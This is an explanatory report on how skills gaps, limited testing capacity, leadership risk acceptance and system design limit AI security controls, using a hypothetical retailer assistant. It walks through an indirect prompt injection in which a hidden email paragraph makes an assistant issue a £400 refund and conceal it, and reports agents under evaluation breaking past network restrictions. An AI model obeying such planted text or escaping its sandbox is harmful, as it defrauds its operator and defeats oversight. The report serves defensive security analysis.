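# Why human factors limit AI security controls: skills, testing capacity and leaders' acceptance of risk

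## What AI security controls require of people

AI security means protecting AI systems from people who try to misuse, corrupt or steal from them. An AI system is a product or service built around a machine-learning model, and it includes the data, tools, permissions and software around the model. Organisations protect it with security controls, which are technical or organisational measures that make an attack less likely or less harmful. Examples include a filter that screens incoming messages and a rule that a manager must approve large payments. People design, set up and maintain these controls, so a control can fail through their mistakes as well as through a flaw in the technology. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the same point in *AI and cyber security*, its 2024 guidance for managers and boards, which gives organisational culture, process and communication as much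 weight as technical measures.

"AI security" can also mean using AI to do security work. A bank does this when it has a model sort alerts about suspicious logins, whereas checking whether its customer chatbot will leak account details is securing an AI system. The two kinds of work require only some of the same skills, but surveys of security staff often group them together, so many of the people counted as having "AI skills" may never have tried to attack a model.

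### One malicious email

A retailer might use an AI assistant to handle its customer-service inbox. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their records and can issue refunds. It counts as an agent because it takes actions as well as producing text. The retailer's developers have written standing instructions for it, such as to answer politely, check the order and give a refund when the policy allows. When an email arrives, ordinary software combines those instructions and the email's text into one long prompt. The model outputs either a reply or a request to use a tool, in a format the software recognises, and the software then does the lookup or makes the payment.

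Suppose a stranger emails a retailer's AI assistant to complain about a late parcel. Below the complaint is a second paragraph in white text on a white background, so a person reading the email would notice nothing odd. It is worded like a note from the retailer's staff. According to the note, a manager has approved a £400 refund, and the assistant should pay it and mention only the parcel in its reply. The software copies the whole email into the prompt, including the hidden paragraph. The model then outputs a refund request, and the payment tool pays it because the assistant has the authority to make such requests. The reply in the sent folder apologises for the late parcel but doesn't mention the refund.

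This is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Specialists call this version indirect because the attacker never logs in and only writes something the system will later process. Criminals already try it on real inboxes. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both human readers and AI assistants.

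### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A language model produces each new token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, David C explains that inside the model there is therefore only a next token, with no distinction between data and instructions. Developers try to separate the two by wrapping outside text in tags, labelling text by role (a user's message, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning) and training the model to give some roles less authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels and warnings as useful engineering that doesn't create a hard security boundary.

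Part of the reason is visible inside the models. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity which role it had assigned to a piece of text. They used identical web text inside different role tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took a conversation about gardening, removed its tags and marked all of it as a user's message. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning at 85% on average and as user text at 2%, so style outweighed the label. The gardening test used one small open model, but role confusion also tracked the success of real attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. The note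 in the retailer's email works largely because it sounds like staff wrote it.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can guarantee a perfect fix inside the model. Suppose a detector has to decide from the model's internal representation whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

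$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two kinds of text have identical representations) to 1 (their representations never overlap). At a distance of 0.9, the best possible detector still mislabels one item in twenty. For single words the overlap is obvious, since instructions and emails both contain "you" and "please". By the time a model acts, though, each word's representation also carries its context, and for those representations the proof assumes the overlap instead of deriving it. Measurements like those of Ye and colleagues make the assumption believable. Pant and colleagues add that a finite amount of training cannot certify a model's behaviour over an unlimited number of re-encodings of the same message. None of this tells a retailer how often its assistant will fail. The result also covers only decisions that the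 model itself makes: a separate program that decides whether a refund goes through falls outside it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, adds the qualifier "if attainable", and classes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

David C wrote the NCSC article because he had noticed that many colleagues with experience in web security misunderstood prompt injection. They thought it was similar to SQL injection, an attack they knew well. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.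 A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, and David C thinks it may never have one.

David C proposes a different comparison, the "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without authority gets a component that has authority to act for them. The stranger cannot pay out the retailer's money, so they get the assistant to do it. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" one and concludes that organisations should work on making attacks rarer and less damaging rather than hope for a cure. Some risk remains after an organisation has applied its controls. Someone has to manage this residual risk for as long as the system runs, and where a system cannot tolerate it, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

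He presents his claim about the future as a judgement ("a good chance"), but there is firmer support for his claim about the present. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of the 2025 generation. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. In one task, similar to the retailer's case, a fake marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An attack generally counted only if the assistant's final answer gave no sign of it. The contestants could see the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind. Still, at 0.5% an attacker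 needs 200 attempts on average for one success, and anyone can email a customer-service inbox.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the contest. But the contest has continued through 2026, and according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), AI developers are now co-sponsoring a bug bounty with large prizes for injections that work against agents in commercial use. This suggests that the developers think such attacks are still possible.

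### Where people enter

Suppose the retailer now adds two controls. A filter scans each incoming email and holds back any that seems to contain instructions. A permission rule in the payment software, outside the model, blocks any refund above £50 until an employee approves it. Both controls are sensible and work as designed, but whether they protect the retailer depends on five tasks that people must do.

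Security staff first have to work out who might attack a system, how, and what to do about it. They call this threat modelling and usually do it before release. If they plan for attacks in the body of an email but forget that customers also attach PDF receipts, their filter will scan only the body and miss instructions hidden in an attachment. Teams also choose their tests from the threat model, as ETSI (2025), the European standards body, recommends in its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems*. In the guide's example, a chatbot's testers concentrate on injection through PDF uploads because that risk was in the threat model. If the threat model had left out PDFs, the testers would probably have missed them too.

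Configuration is where a good rule most easily loses its force. The £50 limit applies to each refund, and if nobody sets a daily total, thirty emails can extract £1,500 without once troubling an employee. Or a developer in a hurry connects the assistant through an account that finance staff use, to which the limit does not apply. ETSI's guide suggests a cheap check: list every connection and permission the assistant has, and ask a security specialist what harm they could do with the same list. (How narrow those permissions should be is a question of system design.)

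People also have to test the controls. AI red teaming means testing an AI system by attacking it as an adversary would, which is different from using AI to attack ordinary systems. Even a careful tester can miss weaknesses by testing in the wrong place. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A retailer's tester who types attacks into a chat window, or tries each one once, may report a clean result for a filter that fails on real mail.

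When a test finds a weakness, removing the capability that the attack used is a sturdier repair than blocking the wording that worked. In one of ETSI's examples, an organisation switches off a chatbot's ability to send email after an injection attack has abused it. A filter that blocks the wording passes the retest, but the next attacker can phrase the request differently. David C warns against lists of known bad phrases for this reason, since there are endless ways to reword an attack. Ye and colleagues see a similar weakness in models trained against known attacks. Such a model may refuse a familiar pattern without detecting that the text comes from an outsider.

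Finally, someone with authority decides whether to release the assistant. Deciding to go ahead despite a known residual risk is called risk acceptance, and the person accountable for the risk is its owner. Suppose the owner hears that the filter catches 99% of test attacks, assumes the problem is solved and raises the refund limit to £500 so that staff have fewer refunds to approve. The filter has not changed, but each attack that gets past it can now cost ten times as much. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product sold with the claim that it can "stop" prompt injection, and such claims are most likely to reach risk owners.

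### The duties in a European standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) now sets out these duties in writing. ETSI adopted this European standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until the end of September 2026 to publish or endorse it. It has 13 principles in five phases, from design to disposal. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice. The requirements bind organisations that claim to meet the standard, but they are not in themselves law. The UK code of practice on which the standard builds is also voluntary.

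The standard assigns duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it and keep it running, and data custodians control the data and its permissions. A retailer that builds its own assistant on a model it bought is both a developer and a system operator. Four of the standard's principles concern people most directly.

| Principle, and on whom it mainly falls | Mandatory ("shall") | Advisory ("should") |
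|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness and training: operators, developers, data custodians | Put AI security into staff training, keep it current and fit it to each role; require all staff to keep up with AI threats; train developers in secure coding and design for AI | Send out updates through several channels |
| 3. Threats and risks: developers, operators | Analyse threats and manage risks; repeat the threat modelling when a setting changes; manage the risk from functions the system does not need (developers); apply controls in line with cost and risk tolerance (operators); pass on threats that developers cannot resolve | Review threat models regularly and cover attacks specific to AI; seek assurance from outside parties responsible for a risk; keep monitoring the infrastructure |
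| 4. Human responsibility: developers, operators | Where human oversight serves as a control, build, verify and maintain the technical measures that let it reduce risk | Provide the means of oversight; make outputs easy to assess; check that the data custodian's controls are in place; tell users which uses the operator prohibits |
| 9. Testing: developers, operators | Test everything before release as part of a security assessment (developers); test again before deployment, with the developers' help (operators) | Use independent testers with relevant technical skills; share findings with operators; check that outputs neither expose the model's inner workings or training data nor give users unintended influence |

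The standard requires testing but only recommends that testers be skilled and independent, and the provisions under principle 9 set no minimum depth for a test. An organisation could meet them with a weak test by unqualified staff. Threat analysis is also mandatory, but covering AI-specific attacks is only recommended. The provision gives three examples of such attacks: data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from), model inversion and membership inference (both ways of extracting information about the training data). Indirect prompt injection appears in the standard's introduction but not in that list, so a team working from the provision alone could write a conforming threat model that omits attacks delivered through a malicious email.

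If the retailer counts an employee's approval of large refunds as a control, the mandatory provision on oversight requires it to verify that the approval reduces risk. The contest results suggest why approval might not reduce risk. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users tend to see only an agent's final response and that the full record of its actions is too long and complex to inspect in practice. An employee who approves refunds based on the assistant's own summary is relying on text that the attacker may have shaped.

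ETSI's position on risks that nobody can remove is close to the NCSC's. Provision 5.1.3-4 asks developers and operators to recognise that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after they apply controls. Under provision 5.1.3-2, developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, so that operators can include them in their own threat models, and operators must tell users. Operators take cost and their own tolerance for risk into account when choosing controls. None of the four principles specifies who may accept the remaining risk, so organisations have to decide that themselves.

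ETSI's accompanying guide, which is purely informative and was written for an earlier version of the standard, is less consistent. One example recommends checking inputs "to prevent prompt injection attacks", the kind of promise that David C tells readers to distrust. In another, developers warn operators that an application which summarises documents may remain open to indirect injection. The guide also recommends that organisations require a completed threat model before they approve a deployment, but it exempts small organisations from that step and suggests that they use standard templates in free diagram software.

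## Four explanations of why the controls fall short

Suppose the retailer's assistant has been running for three months when the finance team notices a series of unexplained refunds. The instructions to issue them came in PDF receipts, which the filter never opened. Some specialists would say that the security staff did not know a model could follow instructions in a PDF. Others would guess that the staff knew but had no time to test attachments, or that an engineer raised the problem and the launch manager overruled her. Systems-security researchers would ask why an assistant that any stranger can write to could trigger payments with so few checks. The retailer has to choose between these explanations before it spends its next £100,000, because each has a different remedy: courses, more testing, a change in who is responsible for the risk, or a rebuilt assistant.

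### Knowledge: staff do not understand the attacks

The professional bodies that train and certify security staff are the most frequent proponents of the view that teams lack skills more than people. When ISC2 (2025), a nonprofit membership organisation, released its annual study of the security workforce, its acting chief executive, Debra Taylor, said that the most pressing concern "isn't headcount but skills". Rob T. Lee, who heads research at the SANS Institute, a large training organisation, agrees in *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026). He wants employers to stop counting vacancies and invest in the people they already have.

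The skills gap affects both security engineers and model builders. Most security engineers trained on software that does what its code specifies, which is poor preparation for a program that may follow instructions in an email. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an early paper on the problem based on interviews with organisations, described security engineers who mostly could not detect or respond to attacks on models, and analysts who assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already secure against such attacks. Model builders, in turn, often lack security knowledge. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), which drew on interviews at European start-ups, described practitioners who did not clearly separate attacks on a model from ordinary IT security. An engineer who confuses the two may secure the server and assume the model is safe.

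This failure affects the rest of the work. A team that has never encountered indirect prompt injection leaves it out of the threat model, so nobody tests for it. The person who approves the release then sees a clean report and has no reason to ask questions. Taylor and Lee put skills ahead of headcount because more people with the same background would all miss the same thing.

ISC2 proposes some AI training for all security professionals and more for specialists. In ISC2's *Advancing AI Security Together* (2026), two of its exam managers say its existing exams now include AI because AI is part of all modern security work. ISC2 is also exploring a deeper specialist qualification. The managers warn that without shared definitions, employers' expectations of roles and skills will differ. ISC2's *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (2026) announced work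 on the qualification in July. In it, the organisation's chief operating officer, Casey Marks, said that security professionals needed a credible way to show they were ready. Scott Beale, ISC2's chief executive, says in Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) that the qualification could also appeal to AI professionals who increasingly need security expertise.

In the July announcement, ISC2 was still asking volunteers to work out which tasks and skills the exam should cover, so the profession had not yet agreed on what its members need to learn. The organisations that report a lack of training also sell it. *SANS Secure AI Blueprint Provides the Roadmap Leaders Need to Adopt AI* divides the skills into protecting AI, using it for defence and governing it, then maps all three to SANS Institute's own courses and certifications. Crouse (2025), in *ISC2 AI Certificate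 Offers Upskilling for Cybersecurity Professionals*, put the price of an existing ISC2 certificate in AI security at about $640. These commercial interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell training, though the diagnosis may still be right.

### Capacity: teams cannot test fast enough

Microsoft's AI red team has attacked machine-learning models since 2018, so ignorance of the methods does not explain its difficulties. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that testing everything by hand became impractical because there were more products and more to test in each one. Models began to accept images and audio, and agents gained tools and higher privileges.

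Some arithmetic shows why this kind of testing takes so long. Suppose a hidden instruction succeeds against the retailer's assistant once in 200 tries, and treat the tries as independent. The chance that a tester sees at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{n},$$

which reaches 95% only at about 600 attempts. If outsiders' text can enter in four places (the body of an email, a PDF, an order note, a web page) and the tester wants to cover ten kinds of attack, that makes 24,000 attempts. At one a minute, one person would need ten working weeks. The result would also apply only to the version tested, and the retailer's supplier may replace the model before the ten weeks are up.

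Repairs add to the testing workload. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, partly because a fix can introduce a new weakness. Each round needs its own tests. If this explanation is right, even fully trained staff at an ordinary company can release systems that nobody has properly examined.

The obvious remedy is automated red teaming, in which software, often another model, generates the attacks and scores the results. Microsoft built a free tool for this called PyRIT. A tester supplies the attacker's goal, and PyRIT can produce variations of a prompt, convert them into other encodings, run multi-step attacks and grade the answers. It automates the repetitive work, which makes up most of the 24,000 attempts.

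Organisations can also buy testing from outside. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for specifications for top-tier red teaming and protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems. It also observes that limited organisational capacity and cost can delay fixes that already exist, which is close to a pure capacity argument. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming, evaluations and audits to AI laboratories and governments, and two of them are co-founders and shareholders. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market and that Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and workshop behind them. RAND, the research organisation that employs some of the other authors, gave independent reviewers this disclosure and had them check for bias.

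### Leadership: staff see the risk but cannot act on it

Here the engineer already knows about PDFs and may even have run the test, but she lacks the authority to delay the launch or the budget to fix what she found.

The fullest account of how this happens comes from research on responsible AI, the work companies do to make AI systems fair, explainable, private and safe. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews several years of studies of the people who do this work. It reports that product teams set the timetable and budget, and the people who check the system must work within them, so the checks become superficial. Senior managers resist requests for more time or money because meeting them would delay a launch. Some practitioners eventually move to work that is properly resourced, and those who stay worry that their reviews are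 turning into form-filling. These problems are worse at start-ups, because many are struggling to survive.

Most of this concerns fairness and transparency, and applying it to security is an analogy. The analogy is reasonable in that both kinds of work delay launches and produce few visible results when they succeed. But a company usually pays for stolen refunds itself, whereas an unfair decision tends to harm someone outside the company. Leaders might therefore listen to security staff more readily than to fairness reviewers.

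TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that chief information security officers (CISOs) may take the blame for incidents they could not prevent when AI risk has no clear owner. *Five Signs Your Organization Is Underestimating AI Risk at Senior Levels*, from ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers, traces part of the problem to traditional approval, which happens at checkpoints before a system goes live. Models, data and uses keep changing afterwards, and it becomes unclear who owns the risk.

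Leaders can each act sensibly, given what they are judged on, and the company will still take more risk than it should. At the retailer, the head of customer service gets the credit for every refund that no employee had to process, while the CISO is held responsible for the fraud.

If that is the cause, the remedy is to make one named risk owner answerable for both the gain and the loss, and to give a CISO who is accountable for incidents the power to hold back a release. The experts in TechTarget's article ask for this match between authority and accountability. Deng and colleagues add that practitioners often win support by pointing to regulation, because legal and compliance departments already command money and attention. They also report that appealing to profit can produce little more than surface compliance. Damore (2026) reports in *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic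 AI* that more than 30 CISOs met weekly and wrote a shared toolkit on governing, controlling and monitoring agents. CISOs are not neutral either, since most of these changes would give them more power or less blame.

### Design: the system depends on people who never err

An operating system does not trust the programs it runs. When a program asks to open a file, the operating system checks whether the program has permission, without anyone first having to establish that it is trustworthy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, whose authors include researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, proposes treating the model inside an agent this way. Designers would assume that an attacker may control what the model asks for, and would enforce security outside the model.

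A reference monitor is software that compares every requested action with a written policy and permits or refuses it. Suppose the model has read an attacker's PDF and requests a £400 refund. The monitor looks up the order, finds that the customer paid £35, and refuses. It never reads the PDF, so the attacker's wording can't affect the decision. This works only if every action passes through the monitor, the model can't alter the monitor, and the policy is right. The monitor is a compensating control, which limits the harm from a weakness that nobody can remove.

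*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that better model training is no substitute, because how reliably a model complies depends on the input and its context. The attacker chooses the input, so a high compliance rate on ordinary email may be a poor predictor of the rate on hostile email.

The systems-security researchers include people in the design problem under a principle they call "human weak link". A good architecture has to allow for users who approve requests they do not understand, administrators who write policies that allow too much, and developers who leave bugs in the monitor. In their view, extra courses and testers help people keep up with a job that the designers should not have given them. Removing a permission also has an advantage over retraining the model, because it cannot allow anything that was previously forbidden if enforcement stays the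 same, whereas retraining a model to resist one attack may weaken it against another.

The strongest objection is that a capable enough agent will find a way out. One incident gives this some support. Agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI, with some of their safeguards switched off, broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without direction from an outside attacker. They got past the network restrictions through a shared service meant for downloading software packages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure to apply the principles fully, because the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf, so not every route passed through a check. That may well be correct, but it makes the position hard to refute, because one can describe almost any escape as a gap in the enforcement.

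*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) offers a friendlier criticism. It argues that checking actions one at a time is not enough, since security depends on an agent's behaviour over time and across components. For example, a run of permitted refunds can defeat the retailer's £50 limit. Companies sell this remedy too. A co-founder of Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents, co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, and the company could profit from that paper's advice on permissions.

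### Where the explanations fit together

Most of these people would accept that there is more than one cause. Lee describes security teams as too overwhelmed by daily operations to develop new skills, which is a capacity problem. ISC2 blames much of the staff shortage on strained budgets, which leaders set. Deng and colleagues find a lack of both expertise and support, and conclude that training alone cannot close the gap. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites Boenisch and colleagues, who trace practitioners' low awareness of threats to employers who put functionality first.

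An example with invented numbers illustrates the remaining disagreement. Suppose the assistant has 40 serious weaknesses. The staff would recognise 30 of them, have time to test for 12, and can get approval to fix 8, so the retailer will fix 8, the smallest of the three numbers. Training the staff to recognise 38 would not increase the number fixed, and neither would adding a second tester. A leader more willing to approve fixes would increase it, but only to 12, because the staff don't have time to test for more. Redesigning the assistant would make many of the 40 weaknesses harmless, whether or not anyone finds them.

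The model separates the four explanations too neatly. Trainers could fairly reply that knowledge also determines which 12 weaknesses staff choose to test, and whether they can explain the danger well enough to get a fix approved. A redesign also needs someone to pay for it. Still, the model shows why an incident report seldom establishes which explanation is right. The unopened PDF is consistent with all four, and telling them apart requires seeing what happens when an organisation changes one thing and leaves the others alone.

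### Where they part

Taylor and Lee think that security teams reach the limits of their knowledge before they run out of staff time. The experience of Microsoft's red team suggests that time runs out first, at least at a company that already has experts. If well-trained teams still release many systems untested, and the attacks they miss are mostly ones they meant to test for, that counts against the knowledge explanation. The capacity explanation would be weaker if teams with plenty of time missed the same attacks as teams with none, because the extra hours would then go into repeating familiar tests. The answer may differ between a large software company and a retailer with three security staff, in which case neither explanation applies generally.

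Training may also work in the classroom without improving work in the office. ISACA's *How AAISM Can Differentiate Information Security Managers* argues that learning on the job is fragmented and reactive, and recommends a structured credential that ISACA itself offers. Deng and colleagues are more hopeful about learning at work, through mentors and colleagues. Their account of deadlines also suggests that newly trained employees may return to jobs where they cannot use what they learned. Testing this requires comparing the work of trained and untrained staff, because exam results don't show whether people apply their training. If both groups write much the same threat models and approve much the same releases, the case for courses is weaker. If trained staff find more weaknesses under the same deadlines and budget, then those who blame leadership have overstated the effect of working conditions.

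The two camps disagree less about automation than they might appear to, because Bullwinkel and colleagues want to keep people in testing. They rely on human testers to decide which risks matter and to design attacks that combine several parts of a system, and on subject experts to judge answers in fields such as medicine. The camps still disagree about how many of those people an organisation must employ itself. An outside firm probably knows more attacks than the retailer's own staff, but the staff know that a developer once connected the assistant through a finance account with no refund limit. The case for replacing in-house testers would look weak if systems kept passing automated and external tests and an insider could then find a serious hole in an afternoon. An in-house team would be hard to justify if outside testers matched such teams on the same systems and continued to do so as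 those systems changed.

People who blame leadership usually picture an executive who hears the warning and goes ahead anyway, but an organisation may also drift into accepting a risk. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher known for attacks on AI products, calls this drift "normalization of deviance" (discussed in Willison, 2025). He borrows the phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An organisation relaxes a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the relaxed version gradually becomes normal. In Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, Rehberger applies the idea to vendors who trust a model's output by default or pass the responsibility to users. If he is right, nobody may ever have decided to accept the risk, and a rule that punishes bad decisions will find few decisions to punish. Company records could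 test both explanations. Signed approvals that state the known weakness and the likely loss would count against drift. Evidence that the people who signed never saw the test results, or did not understand them, would count against deliberate acceptance. Researchers could also give leaders accurate information and see whether they decide differently.

Finally, a safer design might reduce the need for skill or just move it elsewhere. Someone still has to write the policy and the monitor, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists translating ordinary-language rules into enforceable policy as an open problem. Stephen Vintz, co-chief executive of the security company Tenable, gives an example in ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious*. Thousands of employees at one company could use an agent to retrieve financial models and internal messages they had no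 right to see, because of a misconfiguration by the security team. The story is only an illustration, since Vintz sells products in this field and does not name the company.

Moving the skill could still be a large gain. Parameterised queries put the hard part of preventing SQL injection into database software, where a few specialists could get it right for everyone else. If the same can be done for agents, ordinary developers working from a standard template should be able to build assistants that withstand expert attackers. It would count heavily against the design position if they could not, or if organisations with tightly restricted agents suffered as much harm as others because their own staff wrote the policies badly.

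## What surveys show about AI security skills and staffing

*Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, a study of British security jobs by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), distinguishes a skills gap from a skills shortage. A gap means people lack the right skills, while a shortage means too few people are available to do the work. The retailer has a gap if its three security staff have never heard of instructions hidden in a PDF. It has a shortage if they know about such instructions but nobody applies to be the fourth member of the team.

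Most of the evidence on which problem is worse comes from surveys. The largest, ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), covers security work in general. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers how security teams use and govern AI. Pentera, which sells automated security testing, asked American security leaders what stops them from securing AI, and one of its directors, Ryan Dory, summarised the answers in The Hacker News. The British government's figures come from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) and its smaller, earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024).

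| Survey | Who answered, and when | Who ran or paid for it | What it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2 | 16,029 people responsible for cybersecurity, online, mid-2025 | ISC2, which sells certifications | How serious the team's skills needs are, and which skills it needs (the online report prints no wording) |
| Bromiley | 536 practitioners and, separately, 57 senior leaders; published July 2026 | SANS Institute, which sells training, with 14 sponsors | Among other things, "How would you describe your organization's current approach to AI risk management?" |
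| Pentera, in The Hacker News | 300 CISOs and senior security leaders in the US; 2026 report | Pentera, a vendor | The main obstacles to securing AI infrastructure (the article prints no wording) |
| DSIT, breaches survey | 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, August to December 2025 | DSIT and the Home Office; Ipsos did the fieldwork | Whether organisations using, adopting or considering AI have security practices to manage its risks |
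| DSIT, 2024 AI survey | 350 businesses using or planning to use AI, by telephone, January and February 2024 | DSIT; IFF Research did the fieldwork | Whether AI users had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place explicitly regarding the AI technology" |

### Skills against headcount

In ISC2's 2025 study, 59% of respondents said their teams had critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% a year earlier. (ISC2 dates the fieldwork to July and August 2025 in the study, but to May and June in its press release.) For years ISC2 had published a "workforce gap", the number of extra people respondents thought their employers needed. ISC2 says it left this estimate out of the 2025 study because respondents now put skills ahead of headcount.

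The percentages that ISC2 published do not show that skills shortages are a bigger problem than staff shortages, though. Only 34% of respondents said their staffing was right, and 4% said they had too many people. That leaves up to 62% who were at least slightly short of staff, about the same as the 59% who reported serious skills needs. The two problems also share causes. When ISC2 asked why teams lacked skills, 30% said they couldn't find people who had them, 29% said they had no budget to hire enough people, and a quarter said they lacked the time or resources to train their existing staff. A manager who cannot afford a second analyst and a manager whose only analyst has never seen a prompt injection could both report a significant skills need. The 59% figure is therefore good evidence that security teams are under strain, but much weaker evidence that a lack of knowledge is the cause.

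The 15-point jump in one year is also more likely to reflect a change in the work, or greater awareness among staff of what they did not know, than a fall in ability. Security staff are unlikely to have forgotten that much since 2024.

ISC2 does not seem to have published a 2026 edition by early December. In July it released a smaller survey, *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles*, in which 62% of 856 professionals did not believe that AI had reduced the need for foundational security skills (ISC2, 2026). That survey is about doing security work with AI's help, so it does not update the 59% figure.

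SANS Institute's workforce survey had similar results. In *The Real Crisis Is What Your Team Doesn't Know, Starting with AI* (2026), 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills, and 27% reported breaches that they blamed on gaps in capability. But the full report, *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), generally excludes "unknown" and "unsure" answers from its percentages. If one in five of the 947 respondents had been unsure about their team's skills, 60% of the rest would be only 48% of all respondents.

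Pentera's survey gives the most direct support for the knowledge explanation because its questions were about securing AI in particular. Half of the leaders named a lack of internal expertise as a main obstacle, 48% named limited visibility into where their organisation uses AI, and 36% named a lack of tools designed for AI systems. Only 17% named budget. Dory concludes in The Hacker News that many organisations are willing to pay for AI security but lack the skills. Pentera has a product to sell, so this conclusion suits it commercially. The conclusion also fits poorly with ISC2's survey, in which 33% of respondents said their organisations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately.

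Both figures could be right. ISC2 heard mostly from people below director level and asked about security as a whole, whereas Pentera asked senior leaders about AI, which boards are currently keen to discuss. A CISO may easily get approval to buy an AI security product but find it very hard to get approval to hire another person. If so, senior leaders would rarely report the budget problem that their staff describe.

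### What "AI skills" means in the answers

ISC2's respondents named AI most often as a skill their teams needed (41%), ahead of cloud security (36%). In a follow-up question about which AI skills matter most, 42% chose using AI to detect and respond to threats, and 39% chose using it in threat modelling and risk assessment. Defending AI models from attack came third, at 35%. ISC2 appears to have asked this question only of people focused on AI skills. If those were the 41% who had named AI as a need, about 14% of the whole sample chose defending AI models, the skill that the retailer is missing.

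Employers may want AI security skills even less than staff do. 27% of hiring managers said they were prioritising AI skills of any kind, while 44% of other professionals thought such skills were in high demand.

The same ambiguity affects the most quotable number in the SANS survey. Bromiley reports that the share of practitioners who bring AI into their red-team work, which means attacking their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, rose from 33% in 2025 to 61% in 2026. The benefits and worries they mention show that they use AI as a tool for these attacks. They like how AI drafts repair steps from their findings and makes simulated attacks more realistic, and their main fear is that an automated attack will damage a live system. A team could do all of this against ordinary servers without ever trying to inject a prompt into the company's chatbot, so the 61% doesn't measure how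 many organisations red-team their AI systems.

When asked about their part in governing AI, 30% of practitioners reported security assessments and penetration testing of AI. This may overstate how many people test AI systems regularly, because respondents could have counted sending a questionnaire to a supplier as an assessment. Bromiley suspects that many checks on suppliers are form-filling, since 69% of organisations said they assess the AI risks of third parties and 47% also said they trust vendors to manage those risks without an audit.

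All 536 respondents worked for organisations that were using or planning to use AI, so the percentages describe organisations already committed to the technology. The sponsors listed in the survey announcement include Google, Microsoft and Zenity, which sells security for AI agents (SANS Institute, 2026). A survey paid for by companies that sell AI security products is more likely to include questions about AI tools than about, for example, how many hours a week anyone spends testing, though this doesn't make the answers false.

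### Leaders and practitioners

Bromiley emphasises that half of the senior leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, while only 36% of practitioners said the same. Both groups answered an identically worded question, so Bromiley treats the gap as a real difference in perception. If that is right, it supports the view that leaders think they have dealt with a risk when they haven't.

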